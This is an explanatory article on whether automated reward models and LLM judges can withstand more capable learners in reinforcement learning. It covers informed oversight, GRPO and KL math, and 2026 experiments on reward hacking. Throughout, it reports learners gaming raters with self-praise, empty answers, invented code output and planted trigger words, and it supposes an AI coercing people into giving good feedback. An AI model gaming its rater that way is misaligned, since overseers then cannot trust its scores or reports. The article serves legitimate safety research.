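# Can an automated reward model withstand a more capable learner in reinforcement learning?

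## Learners, raters and rewards: the basic set-up

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that attempts with high rewards become more frequent. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. A chess program can take its reward from the rules of chess, but most of what people want from a language model has no such rules, so developers often have a second model produce the reward.

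The learner, which researchers usually call the policy, is the model being trained. The rater is the automated model whose score serves as the reward. Raters sometimes score bad answers highly, and training then makes similar answers more common. Some researchers conclude that a rater must be much smarter than its learner, which is hard to achieve when the learner is already among the most capable models. Whether they are right depends on the details of the training procedure and on what "smarter" means.

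### One training step

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trains two small learners on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The learners have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At each step, the algorithm draws eight problems and the learner writes eight answers to each, with some randomness so that the answers differ. The rater receives the problem and one answer, but not the reference solution, and is prompted to judge whether the final answer is correct, Yes or No. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the rater's preference for "Yes" over "No". The rater is frozen, meaning that it does not change while the learner trains against it.

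The algorithm then compares the eight answers to the same problem. Suppose their rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the top answer gets +1.33 and the bottom two get −1.33 each. The update changes the learner's parameters to make the words in answers with positive advantages more probable in that context, and the words in answers with negative advantages less probable. Training then moves on to the next eight problems. This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and Wang's runs repeat it for 150 to 250 steps.

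Only score differences within the group matter here. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the learning signal disappears. A rater that overscores every answer by the same amount therefore does no damage, but errors that raise one answer's score relative to the others do.

The calculation takes no account of whether an answer is correct. If the answer with reward 0.9 is wrong, the update still pushes it up more than any of the other seven. At step 57 of one of Wang's runs, the learner had to add 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Every line of its solution was right until the last, where it got 31 instead of 41. The rater, a model almost five times the learner's size, gave the solution 0.82. If the other seven answers averaged less than that, the update made this wrong answer more likely.

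### Two kinds of rater

A reward model is a rater that outputs a bare number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard construction. A developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark for the one that people preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to preferences: if the preferred answer has score a and the other has score b, the predicted probability of that preference is σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimises

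loss = −ln σ(a − b)

averaged over all pairs. Say the model currently gives the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If training widens the difference to 3, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. Had the model scored the pair the wrong way round, with a difference of −1, the loss would have been 1.31, and the correction correspondingly stronger. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. A reward model thus learns to rank answers to the same prompt, and its scores have no absolute meaning. That suits GRPO well, since GRPO also uses only comparisons within a prompt, a match that *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) remarks on.

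An LLM judge is a language model that gives its verdict in text. A developer can set one up without preference pairs, by writing instructions and supplying the prompt and the answer. Lambert reproduces a well-known example in which the judge is instructed to compare two answers impartially and not to favour the longer one or the one that comes first. He also reports that judges have tended to score lower than dedicated reward models on benchmarks built to test reward models. But a judge is easy to redirect to a new task, and it can reason in writing before it decides.

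The judge's verdict still has to be converted into a numerical reward. Wang reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, sample their judge eight times per answer and use the share of favourable votes, so six favourable votes give a reward of 0.75. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the usual name for training on an LLM judge's score.

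### What the training maximises

Over a whole run, the standard objective is

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model.

The first term rewards the learner for answers that the rater scores highly. The second penalises it for moving away from the model that training began with, as measured by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the learner's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability under the starting model. An answer whose probability has risen from 1% to 10% contributes ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. With β at 0.1, this reduces the answer's reward by 0.23.

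*Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the KL penalty as a limit on how far the learner can deviate. The strength of that limit depends on β. The best possible learner under this objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 0.3 above another gains a factor of e³, about 20, relative to it. This holds whether the 0.3 reflects better work or a mistake by the rater, because the penalty depends only on distance. Some developers leave the penalty out, and Wang's runs have none.

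### Why the reward comes from a model

Developers can skip the rater when a fixed check exists, such as a known answer or a suite of software tests, and use that check as a verifiable reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, started from the observation that such checks exist mostly in games. Tasks such as writing software for a client or running a business have no score and can be judged only against the intentions of the person who wants them done. Kenton and colleagues name summaries of long documents, open-ended research and subjective value judgements as tasks without ground truth.

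It would take people too long to score every attempt themselves. Wang's toy run, which uses a model that does grade-school arithmetic, produces 64 answers per step, or 9,600 in 150 steps. At five minutes an answer, reading them would take 800 hours. Large runs produce millions of attempts, many of them very long. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the ideal reward as how happy a user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail, and notes that nobody has time to provide this for every training example. Training therefore uses a quicker approximation.

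Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it, which makes the approximation plausible. If they are right, a rater can be useful without being able to do the learner's job. They also list exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer is about as hard as finding it.

### Measuring exploitation

Exploitation, which most researchers call reward hacking, means that the learner gains reward through the rater's errors rather than through better work. Experimenters cannot detect it from the reward alone, because the score rises in both cases. They need a gold standard, a measure that they treat as true quality and withhold from both the rater and the learner. Much of the research uses mathematics for this reason, since true answers exist and experimenters can withhold them. For open-ended tasks, experimenters often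 use a stronger model's score instead.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls the withheld check a "hidden anchor". A 4-billion-parameter model wrote answers to GSM8K problems, judged them itself, and trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low with an answer format that suppresses step-by-step reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy started near 84%, and the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy was only about 9 percentage points. The larger gap came from a learner that was wrong most of the time and so gave the judge many wrong answers to accept.

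A learner's accuracy can stay flat because the rater is poor or because the training recipe is too short or too weak to teach anything. To find out which, Wang repeated the recipe with the gold standard as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter learner then gained about 5 percentage points, so the judges were the reason it had not improved with their rewards. The smaller learner showed no detectable gain even with gold-standard rewards, so the cause of its flat accuracy remains unclear. Gold standards also contain errors. Of 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the automatic check had marked wrong, the check was mistaken on 17.

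Most of the statistics in this literature can be read from a table. Here are ten invented answers, five of them correct, and a rater that accepts any answer it scores above 0.5.

| Answer | Gold standard | Rater's score | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | correct | 0.95 | accept |
| B | wrong | 0.90 | accept |
| C | correct | 0.85 | accept |
| D | correct | 0.80 | accept |
| E | wrong | 0.70 | accept |
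| F | correct | 0.60 | accept |
| G | wrong | 0.40 | reject |
| H | correct | 0.35 | reject |
| I | wrong | 0.20 | reject |
| J | wrong | 0.10 | reject |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts, here two of five (B and E), or 0.4. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, here four of five, or 0.8. Both rates depend on the threshold, unlike AUC, which is the chance that the rater scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The table has 25 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. A outscores all five wrong answers, C and D four each, F three and H two, for a total of 18 pairs and an AUC of 0.72. Wang's judges started with AUCs between 0.68 and 0.89.

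Now suppose that training continues until every wrong answer resembles B and scores 0.90, while the correct answers stay as they are. The learner is still right half the time, but the false-positive rate is now 1.0 and the rater accepts nine answers out of ten. The AUC has dropped to 0.2, well below guessing, because only A still outscores the wrong answers. The rater's parameters have not changed, but the false-positive rate and AUC depend on the batch of answers being rated, which the learner produces. A rater's static accuracy, its accuracy on a fixed set of answers outside training, can therefore be high even when the reward has stopped tracking quality.

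Kenton and colleagues measure the same decay with a different statistic, a correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They count a decline in this correlation over training as reward hacking. Over-optimisation refers more narrowly to the stage when the rater's score still rises while gold-standard quality falls.

### What "smarter" can mean

In the claim that a rater must be smarter than its learner, "smarter" can mean larger, better at solving the task, or better at judging answers. These traits often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but the experiments show that they don't always.

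Size is the number of parameters. Wang tested judges on the 0.5-billion-parameter learner's answers before any training against a judge. A 3-billion-parameter judge from the Qwen family had an AUC of 0.84, and a Llama judge of about the same size had 0.76. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters only matched the smaller Qwen. Another of Wang's judges had 0.39 times the parameters of its learner but solved nearly as many problems (58.5% against 61%). Its AUC was slightly higher than that of a judge two and a half times its size, though Wang computed no margin of error for that difference.

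Solving skill is how often the rater gets the right answer when it does the task itself. Kenton and colleagues tested their judge this way, and it solved about two thirds of the problems. Their learner started slightly below the "weaker" judge and overtook it after a little training. The capability gap, which is the difference in ability between rater and learner, therefore changed sign during the run.

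Judging skill is how well the rater separates good answers from bad ones, and a model that solves problems well can still judge poorly. Zhou shows this with a single model in two conditions, so size and knowledge were the same in both. The judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when the prompt showed it an answer and told it to recompute the solution and compare. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one shown. Any statement about a capability gap therefore needs to specify the measure used. Wang, for instance, compares the rater's AUC with the learner's accuracy, which sets judging in one model against solving in the other.

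### A strict question and a weak one

"Can a rater withstand a more capable learner?" combines two questions, and people who disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different ones.

Strictly, the question is whether a rater can have no exploitable flaws, so that the highest-scoring answers would still be the best ones however long training continued. Such a rater seems unlikely. Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward is a learned model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay on a machine-learning blog, extends the point to nearly every reward, even victory in a game of Go, since the game runs on a computer that a player could in theory hack.

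In its weak form, the question is whether training against a rater raises gold-standard quality, and keeps it up, for as many steps or as much KL divergence as the developer needs. The same essay acknowledges that the limit of unlimited optimisation may be very far away in practice. Leike and colleagues wrote similarly in 2018 that complete trust in a system is impossible and unnecessary, and that it is enough to be confident that each new system is better aligned than the current ones.

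The weak form is still demanding, because a rater that holds for 100 steps is of little use to a developer who does not know to stop there. A developer with a gold standard could measure quality during training and keep the model from the point where it peaked. But as Kenton and colleagues stress, the tasks that need a rater are the ones where no such measurement is available, so the developer cannot tell when quality peaks.

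## The argument that a rater must be smarter than its learner

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described what he called the reward engineering problem. A developer wants to train an agent, A, for situations that have no simple goal, and must choose rewards so that A behaves well if it learns to earn a lot of reward. To make the problem feasible, Christiano assumed that the developer can consult another agent, H, any number of times, and that H is "smarter" than A and makes good decisions. A is the learner. H may be a person, but if it is a model whose score becomes the reward, it is the rater.

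The claim that a rater must be smarter than its learner turns this assumption into a requirement. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether or not they deserve their scores.
2. If the rater's estimate of quality is at least as good as the learner's own, the learner's best strategy is to do good work.
3. A rater that is smarter than the learner has an estimate at least that good.
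4. A rater that is not smarter will overrate some bad answers that the learner can produce, and training will find them.
5. A learner that has trained on such mistakes ends up with bad habits or bad motives.

Premise 1 follows from the update rule. Premises 2 and 3 would make a smarter rater sufficient, while 4 and 5 would make it necessary. Christiano assumed a smarter rater and looked for ways to use it, rather than arguing that one was necessary. His condition for scoring A's behaviour directly was that H be better informed than A about what is good, which H could be without being smarter than A.

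### Why a better estimate makes good work pay

Write U for an answer's true quality and R for the rater's score. Suppose that the rater knows everything the learner knows about the answer, and perhaps more, and that its score is its average expectation of U. Then

E[R | what the learner knows] = E[U | what the learner knows],

where E[X | Y] is the expected value of X given Y. This is the law of iterated expectations. In words, the learner's best forecast of the score equals its best forecast of the quality. It cannot pick out an answer that it expects the rater to overrate, so looking for high scores and looking for good answers come to the same thing.

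jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, a wiki entry on the problem, calls such a score an efficient estimate relative to the learner. An efficient rater can still make mistakes, as long as the learner cannot predict them. Christiano made the same allowance when he wrote that a reward need only capture people's preferences "for all that the agent can tell".

The equation fails as soon as the learner has a relevant fact that the rater lacks. For example, a rater might see only whether a program is tidy. If 80% of tidy programs and 60% of untidy ones worked in the past, it gives them scores of 0.8 and 0.6, which are right on average for those past programs. But if the learner can tell that the tidy program it is about to write will crash and that an untidy alternative will work, it still earns 0.8 for the tidy program and only 0.6 for the untidy one. A smarter rater would do better only if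 it could discover that the tidy program crashes.

### How a smarter rater can know less

Christiano recognized early on that a rater might be unable to judge a learner's work even if the rater is much smarter. Suppose the task is to draw an original picture, and the learner copies an existing one with some changes. The learner needs to look at only one picture, but the rater has to compare the result with every existing picture to establish that it is original, and being smarter does not reduce the number of comparisons.

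The Sudoku example from jessicat shows how a learner may "think thoughts" that the rater does not, even when the rater is better at the task. The puzzle has many solutions, and the task is to fill in some of the cells in a way that fits at least one of them. The learner solves the whole puzzle and submits part of its solution. The rater also solves the puzzle but finds a different solution. It can't judge the learner's cells from the mismatch, since most correct solutions disagree with each other. It would have to fix those cells and check whether the rest can be completed. A computer can do this almost at once on an ordinary nine-by-nine grid, but the work can grow very quickly with the size of the grid, and on a large enough one the rater runs out of time. The learner avoids this problem because it had the whole solution before it chose which part to submit.

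In the Sudoku example, the remedy is easy because the learner can show its full solution and the rater only has to check that every row, column and box contains each digit once. A second example from jessicat has no such remedy. The task is to produce pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages, but the rater cannot tell pictures with messages from pictures without, so it has to score them all alike. A comment on *Informed oversight*, Arbital's copy of the same entry, explains that the Sudoku learner can justify its answer, while there is no short proof that a cat picture is good, only a proof that it is bad if someone finds a message.

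In most real work, a learner can easily justify some things but not others. For example, it can justify a line of code by pointing to the specification, but it cannot easily prove that the program has no security hole.

One response is to show the rater how the learner arrived at its answer. Christiano noted that this is straightforward when the learner visibly looked at a painting while copying it, but much harder when it had memorised the painting in its parameters. Another response is to train the learner to explain itself. But useful information sometimes lowers the score, so a learner trying to raise its score has a reason to leave that information out. According to the comment on Arbital, rewarding information separately leads the learner to choose answers because they give it a lot to explain.

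Christiano uses the term "informed oversight" for what the rater needs, which is the ability to work out everything the learner knows about how good a proposed action is. Greater ability helps a rater do this but does not guarantee it, so premise 3 is false as a general statement. A less able rater can also be fully informed. For example, a rater far worse at Sudoku than the learner is fully informed once it has the completed grid. Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, tries to build an informed rater by giving a weaker one the help of many copies of the learner.

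### Exploitation without intent

Christiano hoped that a smarter rater with access to the learner's thinking could catch an attack while the learner was preparing it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that the learner might exploit the rater without preparing an attack. Suppose the learner is thinking about something unrelated, and this line of thought happens to trigger a flaw in the rater. The answer scores well, so the training update makes that line of thought more common. Training then pushes the learner towards the flaw, even though the learner never planned to deceive anyone.

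The wrong picture sum that Wang's judge rated highly fits this description, since nothing about it suggests that the learner meant to mislead.

Dai's point also exposes a gap in premise 2. The equation describes what the learner can predict at one moment, but training acts on the scores that answers actually receive. If the learner happens to produce an answer that the rater overrates, that answer gets a high score even if neither model could have foreseen the error. After enough such scores, the learner's behavior reflects the rater's errors, and the rater's estimate is no longer efficient. Dai suspected that the root of the problem was that the learner retains something from every score, while the rater judges each new answer with the same fixed knowledge. Christiano agreed that access to past training data might help the rater, but saw no guarantee that it would use the data as well as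 the learner had.

In the same discussion, someone replied to Dai that many natural attacks rely on knowledge the rater lacks, so an informed rater would stop them. Training also changes the learner slowly, which would let developers search back through saved versions for the one where a flaw entered. Dai answered that ruling out one class of attack does little good, and that even a crude search will find the rest with enough computing power. He seems to be right about a frozen rater, since its errors don't change while the number of sampled answers grows. Researchers at Google DeepMind likewise hypothesise that enough training will defeat any frozen rater, but the equation doesn't show how much training that would take.

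### Refusing what the rater cannot follow

Dai also asked why the rater could not give a low score to anything it fails to understand. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a learner trained under this rule would never take them. In *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and give up a large range of things the AI could have done for them.

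A developer can accept refusal on tasks where the rater can understand nearly everything worth doing. At the frontier, where no smarter rater is available, refusal would remove much of the reason to train a more capable learner.

Another way to avoid needing a smarter rater is to penalise bad answers so heavily that the rater needs to catch only a few of them. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a check that detects forbidden actions with a small probability, and a penalty that grows as that probability shrinks. For example, if a forbidden answer earns 1 point when missed and loses 100 points when caught, and the check catches it one time in a hundred, its expected reward is 0.99 − 1.00, just below zero. The rater can therefore be much less informed than the learner.

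The scheme is sensitive to false alarms. If the check wrongly flags one honest answer in a thousand, honest work loses a tenth of a point on average. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also cancels the scaling that the scheme depends on. In a group of eight where seven answers score the same and one scores lower, the low one gets an advantage of −√7, about −2.65, whether the penalty was 10 points or 10,000. A developer would have to drop the division and then handle updates that are tiny at most steps and enormous at a few.

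### Is judging easier than producing?

Premise 4 assumes that a rater needs about as much ability as a learner to keep up with it. But the rater only has to judge what the learner produces, and judging may be the easier job, as Leike and colleagues assumed in 2018. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes this idea as the common theme of many methods for supervising AI on hard tasks. Leike, who had run experiments on such methods at OpenAI, applies the idea even to alignment research, where correct answers are rarely available. Contrary to the requirement that a rater be smarter than its learner, he concludes that a monitor about the same size as the agent is enough if bad behaviour is easier to detect than to produce and developers can get the monitor to use its full ability.

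John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in 2022 to the general principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one. People who believe it tend to think of equations or passwords, where a solution is hard to find and easy to check. Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NP, which is defined by having solutions that are quick to check, so it is no surprise that checking looks easier there. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of producing a program that eventually stops, which is easy even though no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it stops.

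A rater could avoid the counterexample by accepting only programs of a simple kind, such as those whose loops run a fixed number of times. This is refusal again, and it excludes any useful programs that are not of that kind. Wentworth's example disproves the universal claim but does not show how often real tasks resemble it.

Besides how hard it is to do a task and to judge the result, training depends on how hard it is to produce a failure that passes for a success. For example, a learner can invent a citation in one line, and a rater can expose it within a minute if it has a library to search, but not otherwise. Training will favour the invented citation if it scores as well as a real one and is easier to produce. So even if ordinary answers are easier to judge than to produce, the answers that training selects may still be too hard to judge.

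Leike's own evidence is mixed. His team trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, with a gap of up to four orders of magnitude. The larger models clearly outperformed their supervisors on a range of language tasks, but barely did so on reward modelling, the rater's own task of predicting which response people prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that training on human feedback will stop scaling once models are smarter than the people who rate them, but warned that people differ from small models. Because the larger models learned from fixed labels, the experiment provides little evidence about exploitation.

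Another of his experiments tested judging more directly. The team trained a model to point out bugs and asked people to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. If bugs are hard to find but easy to confirm, people should do better with the model's help. They did on average, but the difference was within the noise, and Leike called the result a "resounding 'maybe'".

The most interesting of these results shows that training affects how hard a learner's answers are to judge. The team trained one model to solve grade-school math problems correctly and convince a small verifier, and another to solve them incorrectly and still convince it. Over successive rounds, people with 45 seconds per problem became more accurate at judging the solutions. When the team rewarded correctness alone, people became less accurate. However, the models that learned to write checkable solutions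 fell well short of the ability the team thought they could have reached.

### Turner's case against robust grading

Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, rejected the requirement for a different reason in several posts in 2022. In one he advised against aligning agents to evaluations of plans, meaning designs in which an agent searches for the plan that a grader scores highest. Such a grader has to withstand every plan the agent can think of, including plans that score well only because they mislead it. A more capable agent searches harder, so the grader has to improve as well. Turner thinks the design itself is the mistake, because it makes one part of the system search for another part's errors.

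He gives the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She can raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about how she would evaluate his behaviour. The second child gains by finding things she would wrongly approve of, so she has to be hard to fool for as long as he is looking. The first child has no use for such things, even if he knows of some, because doing them would not be working hard.

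Turner then separates the reward from the learner's goal. Reward changes the learner's parameters through the answers the learner writes. If the rater would give full marks to some absurd text but the learner never writes it, the flaw has no effect. On this view, an imperfect rater can give the learner good motives if it is right often enough about the answers that come up, especially early in training. A learner with those motives would avoid exploiting the rater's errors, much as a mathematician who wants to prove a theorem would probably refuse a drug that only made them feel they had proved it.

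This is an attack on premise 5 and on the strict reading of premise 4. It works well against the demand for a rater with no exploitable flaws, but is less convincing for a long training run. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes reinforcement learning as sculpting an AI's motives to fit its reward ever more closely. Training that goes on too long also fits them to the reward's mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, the AI may come to favour forcing people to give good feedback. Stopping early would avoid this, but the developer would need to know when to stop.

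Dai's point about intent is also a problem for Turner's argument. Turner's learner isn't trying to find the rater's errors, but training still samples answers and reinforces those that score best. A learner that tries to add correctly will still make slips, and if the rater scores some of them highly, training will make them more frequent whatever the learner intended. Turner can reply that well-motivated learners produce fewer answers that the rater wrongly rewards, which would slow this process. Whether it slows enough depends on the length of the run and how often such slips occur.

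Good motives are also hard to confirm. A learner that wants to do good work and one that wants a high score behave alike on every answer that the rater scores correctly. They differ only where the rater is wrong, and there the learner that wants a high score gets more reward.

### Which premises an experiment can test

Premise 2 follows mathematically from its assumption about what the rater knows. The other premises depend on facts about models and tasks, and experimenters can test them if they have a gold standard.

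Researchers can separate ability from information by keeping the rater fixed and varying how much of the learner's working it sees. *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* outlines a version in which the rater receives a copy of the learner's network, and the learner chooses how much random noise to add to the copy. The proposal predicts that the learner will look for an internal code that it can read easily but the rater cannot.

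Testing premise 4 requires a grid of training runs that pairs learners of different ability with raters of different ability. If the capability gap matters, quality should peak sooner or fall lower afterwards when a stronger learner trains against the same rater. If only the rater's own skill matters, changing the learner should make little difference. Size, solving skill and judging skill need to be measured separately.

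Where no gold standard exists, Leike suggests tampering with an answer of unknown quality by inserting a flaw, then checking whether the rater scores the altered version lower. He acknowledges that inserted flaws may not look like natural ones. They may look even less like the flaws that survive thousands of training steps because the rater missed them.

Experimenters could test Turner's claim by taking two equally able learners, training only one of them beforehand to report its uncertainty and mistakes, and then training both against the same flawed rater. If exploitation spreads as fast in both, the earlier training gave no protection. The runs would have to be long, because the objection is that the protection wears off.

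Such experiments are easy to get wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique of that paper, found that about 35% of the prompts in the programming task were cut short before they reached the learner, and that its outputs were limited to 384 tokens, or word pieces. The output limit may have pushed the learner towards dense programs that people find hard to read. The experimenters replied that truncation and limited information are part of realistic human evaluation. If the critics are right, though, people may have misjudged some of the programs because the learner had too little room to write them clearly.

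## How training finds and spreads a rater's errors

According to premise 4, training will find the bad answers that a rater overrates. A short calculation shows why this can happen even when such answers are rare at first.

### Selection in a small example

Suppose that 60% of a learner's first answers are correct, 38% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% share one particular error. The rater accepts 80% of the correct answers, 20% of the ordinary wrong ones, and 99% of those with the particular error. Each round of training multiplies each type's share by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to sum to 100%.

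| Round | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Flawed type | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% | 57.6% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 13.2% | 3.4% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 93.2% | 0.9% | 5.9% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 0.0% | 21.9% | 84.2% |
| 16 | 49.8% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 89.5% |
| 30 | 4.8% | 0.0% | 95.2% | 98.1% |

A type of answer becomes more common whenever the rater accepts it more often than the average answer. Correct answers gain share at first because ordinary wrong answers keep the average acceptance rate low. By round 3 the ordinary wrong answers have almost disappeared, the average has passed 80%, and correct answers begin to lose share to the flawed type. The acceptance rate rises in every round, so a developer who could see only the last column would not know that quality had peaked in round 3.

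After n rounds, the ratio of flawed to correct answers is

(0.02 / 0.60) × (0.99 / 0.80)ⁿ.

In this formula, the flaw's starting rarity counts only once, while the rater's preference for it compounds every round. If the flawed type started ten times rarer, at 0.2%, it would still overtake correct answers, after 27 rounds instead of 16. But if the rater accepted it 79% of the time, slightly less often than correct answers, it would never overtake them.

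The rater's average accuracy barely reflects this difference. The rater judges 78.4% of the starting answers correctly. Cutting its acceptance of the flawed type from 99% to 79% raises that to only 78.8% but prevents the takeover. Cutting its acceptance of ordinary wrong answers from 20% to 5% raises accuracy to 84.1%, yet the takeover still comes in round 16. The outcome depends on how often the rater accepts the worst error the learner can reach, compared with how often it accepts correct answers. A rater that rejects fewer correct answers is therefore safer. If it accepted 95% of them, the flawed type would need 83 rounds to take over.

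A KL penalty acts like a limit on the number of rounds. After n rounds, each type's share is proportional to its starting share times its acceptance rate to the power n. If the reward is the logarithm of the acceptance rate, these are also the optimal shares under a KL penalty with β = 1/n. A strong penalty would stop this learner near round 3 and a weak one near round 30.

The example leaves out a lot, including that real learners also get better at the task and that an update favouring one answer affects similar answers.

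### Errors that a learner can repeat

The flawed type of answer spreads because the rater makes the same mistake each time it sees one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such systematic errors from random ones, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A learner cannot learn to trigger random errors, because the rater is equally likely to misjudge every kind of wrong answer.

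Learners can tolerate many random errors, though how many varies. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The learner, which had 7 billion parameters, still scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A learner from another model family collapsed with 30% reversed.

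Systematic errors can do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues trained learners on sums of decimal numbers with an exact checker, then made the checker also accept any answer containing a chosen word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with the clean checker, levelled off at 64.3% when the chosen word was a polite opening, and fell to 0.6% when it was a word associated with programming. The learner took up the style of answer that goes with the word instead of just inserting the word into its usual solution. In the programming case, it wrote code and invented the output.

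In these runs, rare triggers that appeared with wrong answers tended to die out. This seems to contradict the small example, but here the checker accepted every correct answer. A flawed answer could score as high as a correct one but no higher, so the flaw had no compounding advantage and its starting frequency mattered much more.

Another of their comparisons shows that a checker's initial error rate can be a poor guide to the harm it does. One checker accepted wrong answers within some distance of the true one, above or below, and made the learner's accuracy level off. The experimenters then kept only the half of that range on one side of the true answer. The new checker made fewer errors at the start but did more harm, probably because it rewarded the learner for consistently guessing too high or too low.

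### What the learner samples and the rater rewards

Training can reinforce a flaw only if the learner produces it and the rater rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity called exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those that the rater accepts.

A flaw's exposure is the expected number of answers per training step that contain the flaw and are rewarded anyway. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and gets past the rater 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. Developers can measure both rates before training, the first by sampling answers from the starting learner and the second by showing the rater flawed answers.

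Lyu and colleagues trained a learner with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using LLM judges that compared its answers with a reference. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematical work, and the experiment covered 14 known types of these answers. The untrained learner produced them only 19 times in 174,760 answers. At that rate, even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded one only about every 36 steps, and in control runs of 300 steps the learner exploited none of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the learner to produce each type at a chosen rate, and changed the rates between runs so that the same type was common in one run and rare in another.

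The learner exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw to take off was the one with the highest exposure. Predicting that flaw from the judge's false-positive rate alone would have been correct in 6 of them, and predicting it from the learner's sampling rate alone would have been correct in 2. The time to takeoff was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and each flaw took off after the judge had rewarded it a few hundred times.

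Static accuracy was a poor guide to how well a judge withstood the learner. On hard problems, the learner exploited the more accurate of two closely related judges (0.979 against 0.933) in all three runs, and the less accurate one in only one run, because the more accurate judge was more likely to accept some of the flaws that the learner produced.

Exposure predicts which flaw takes off first but not which one lasts. In several runs, the first flaw later gave way to one that the judge accepted more often. Frequency matters most early on, when a flaw competes mainly with rejected answers. Once accepted flaws fill most of each group, only a flaw with a higher acceptance rate can still spread. Blocking the winning flaw with a rule did not help for long. In the two runs where the experimenters tried it, another flaw took off just 10 and 20 steps later than the first one had.

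All of the exploitation took place on problems that the learner could rarely solve. The judges accepted empty answers equally often on easy and hard problems. But on easy problems, most of the other answers in the group also passed, so an accepted empty answer earned about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

This is good evidence about which of several known flaws a learner will exploit first. It is weaker evidence about unlisted flaws. The learner was also small and had been taught its flaws on purpose.

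Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in the rater instead. A judge with 27 billion parameters scored a 4-billion-parameter learner against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They tested each bias on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, for a total of eight runs.

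The learner exploited six of the eight biases, starting between steps 68 and 478. Self-praise took longest, at 478 steps on one dataset and 460 on the other, while the favoured words took 116 and 91. In the first 60 steps, the odds of finding self-praise in a good answer were about half those in a poor one. Rewarding quality therefore discouraged self-praise at first, and the bonus had to overcome that. It did not discourage the favoured words. With three exploited biases on each dataset, this pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the results of Egashira and colleagues, who also found that a flaw spreads more easily when it accompanies correct work.

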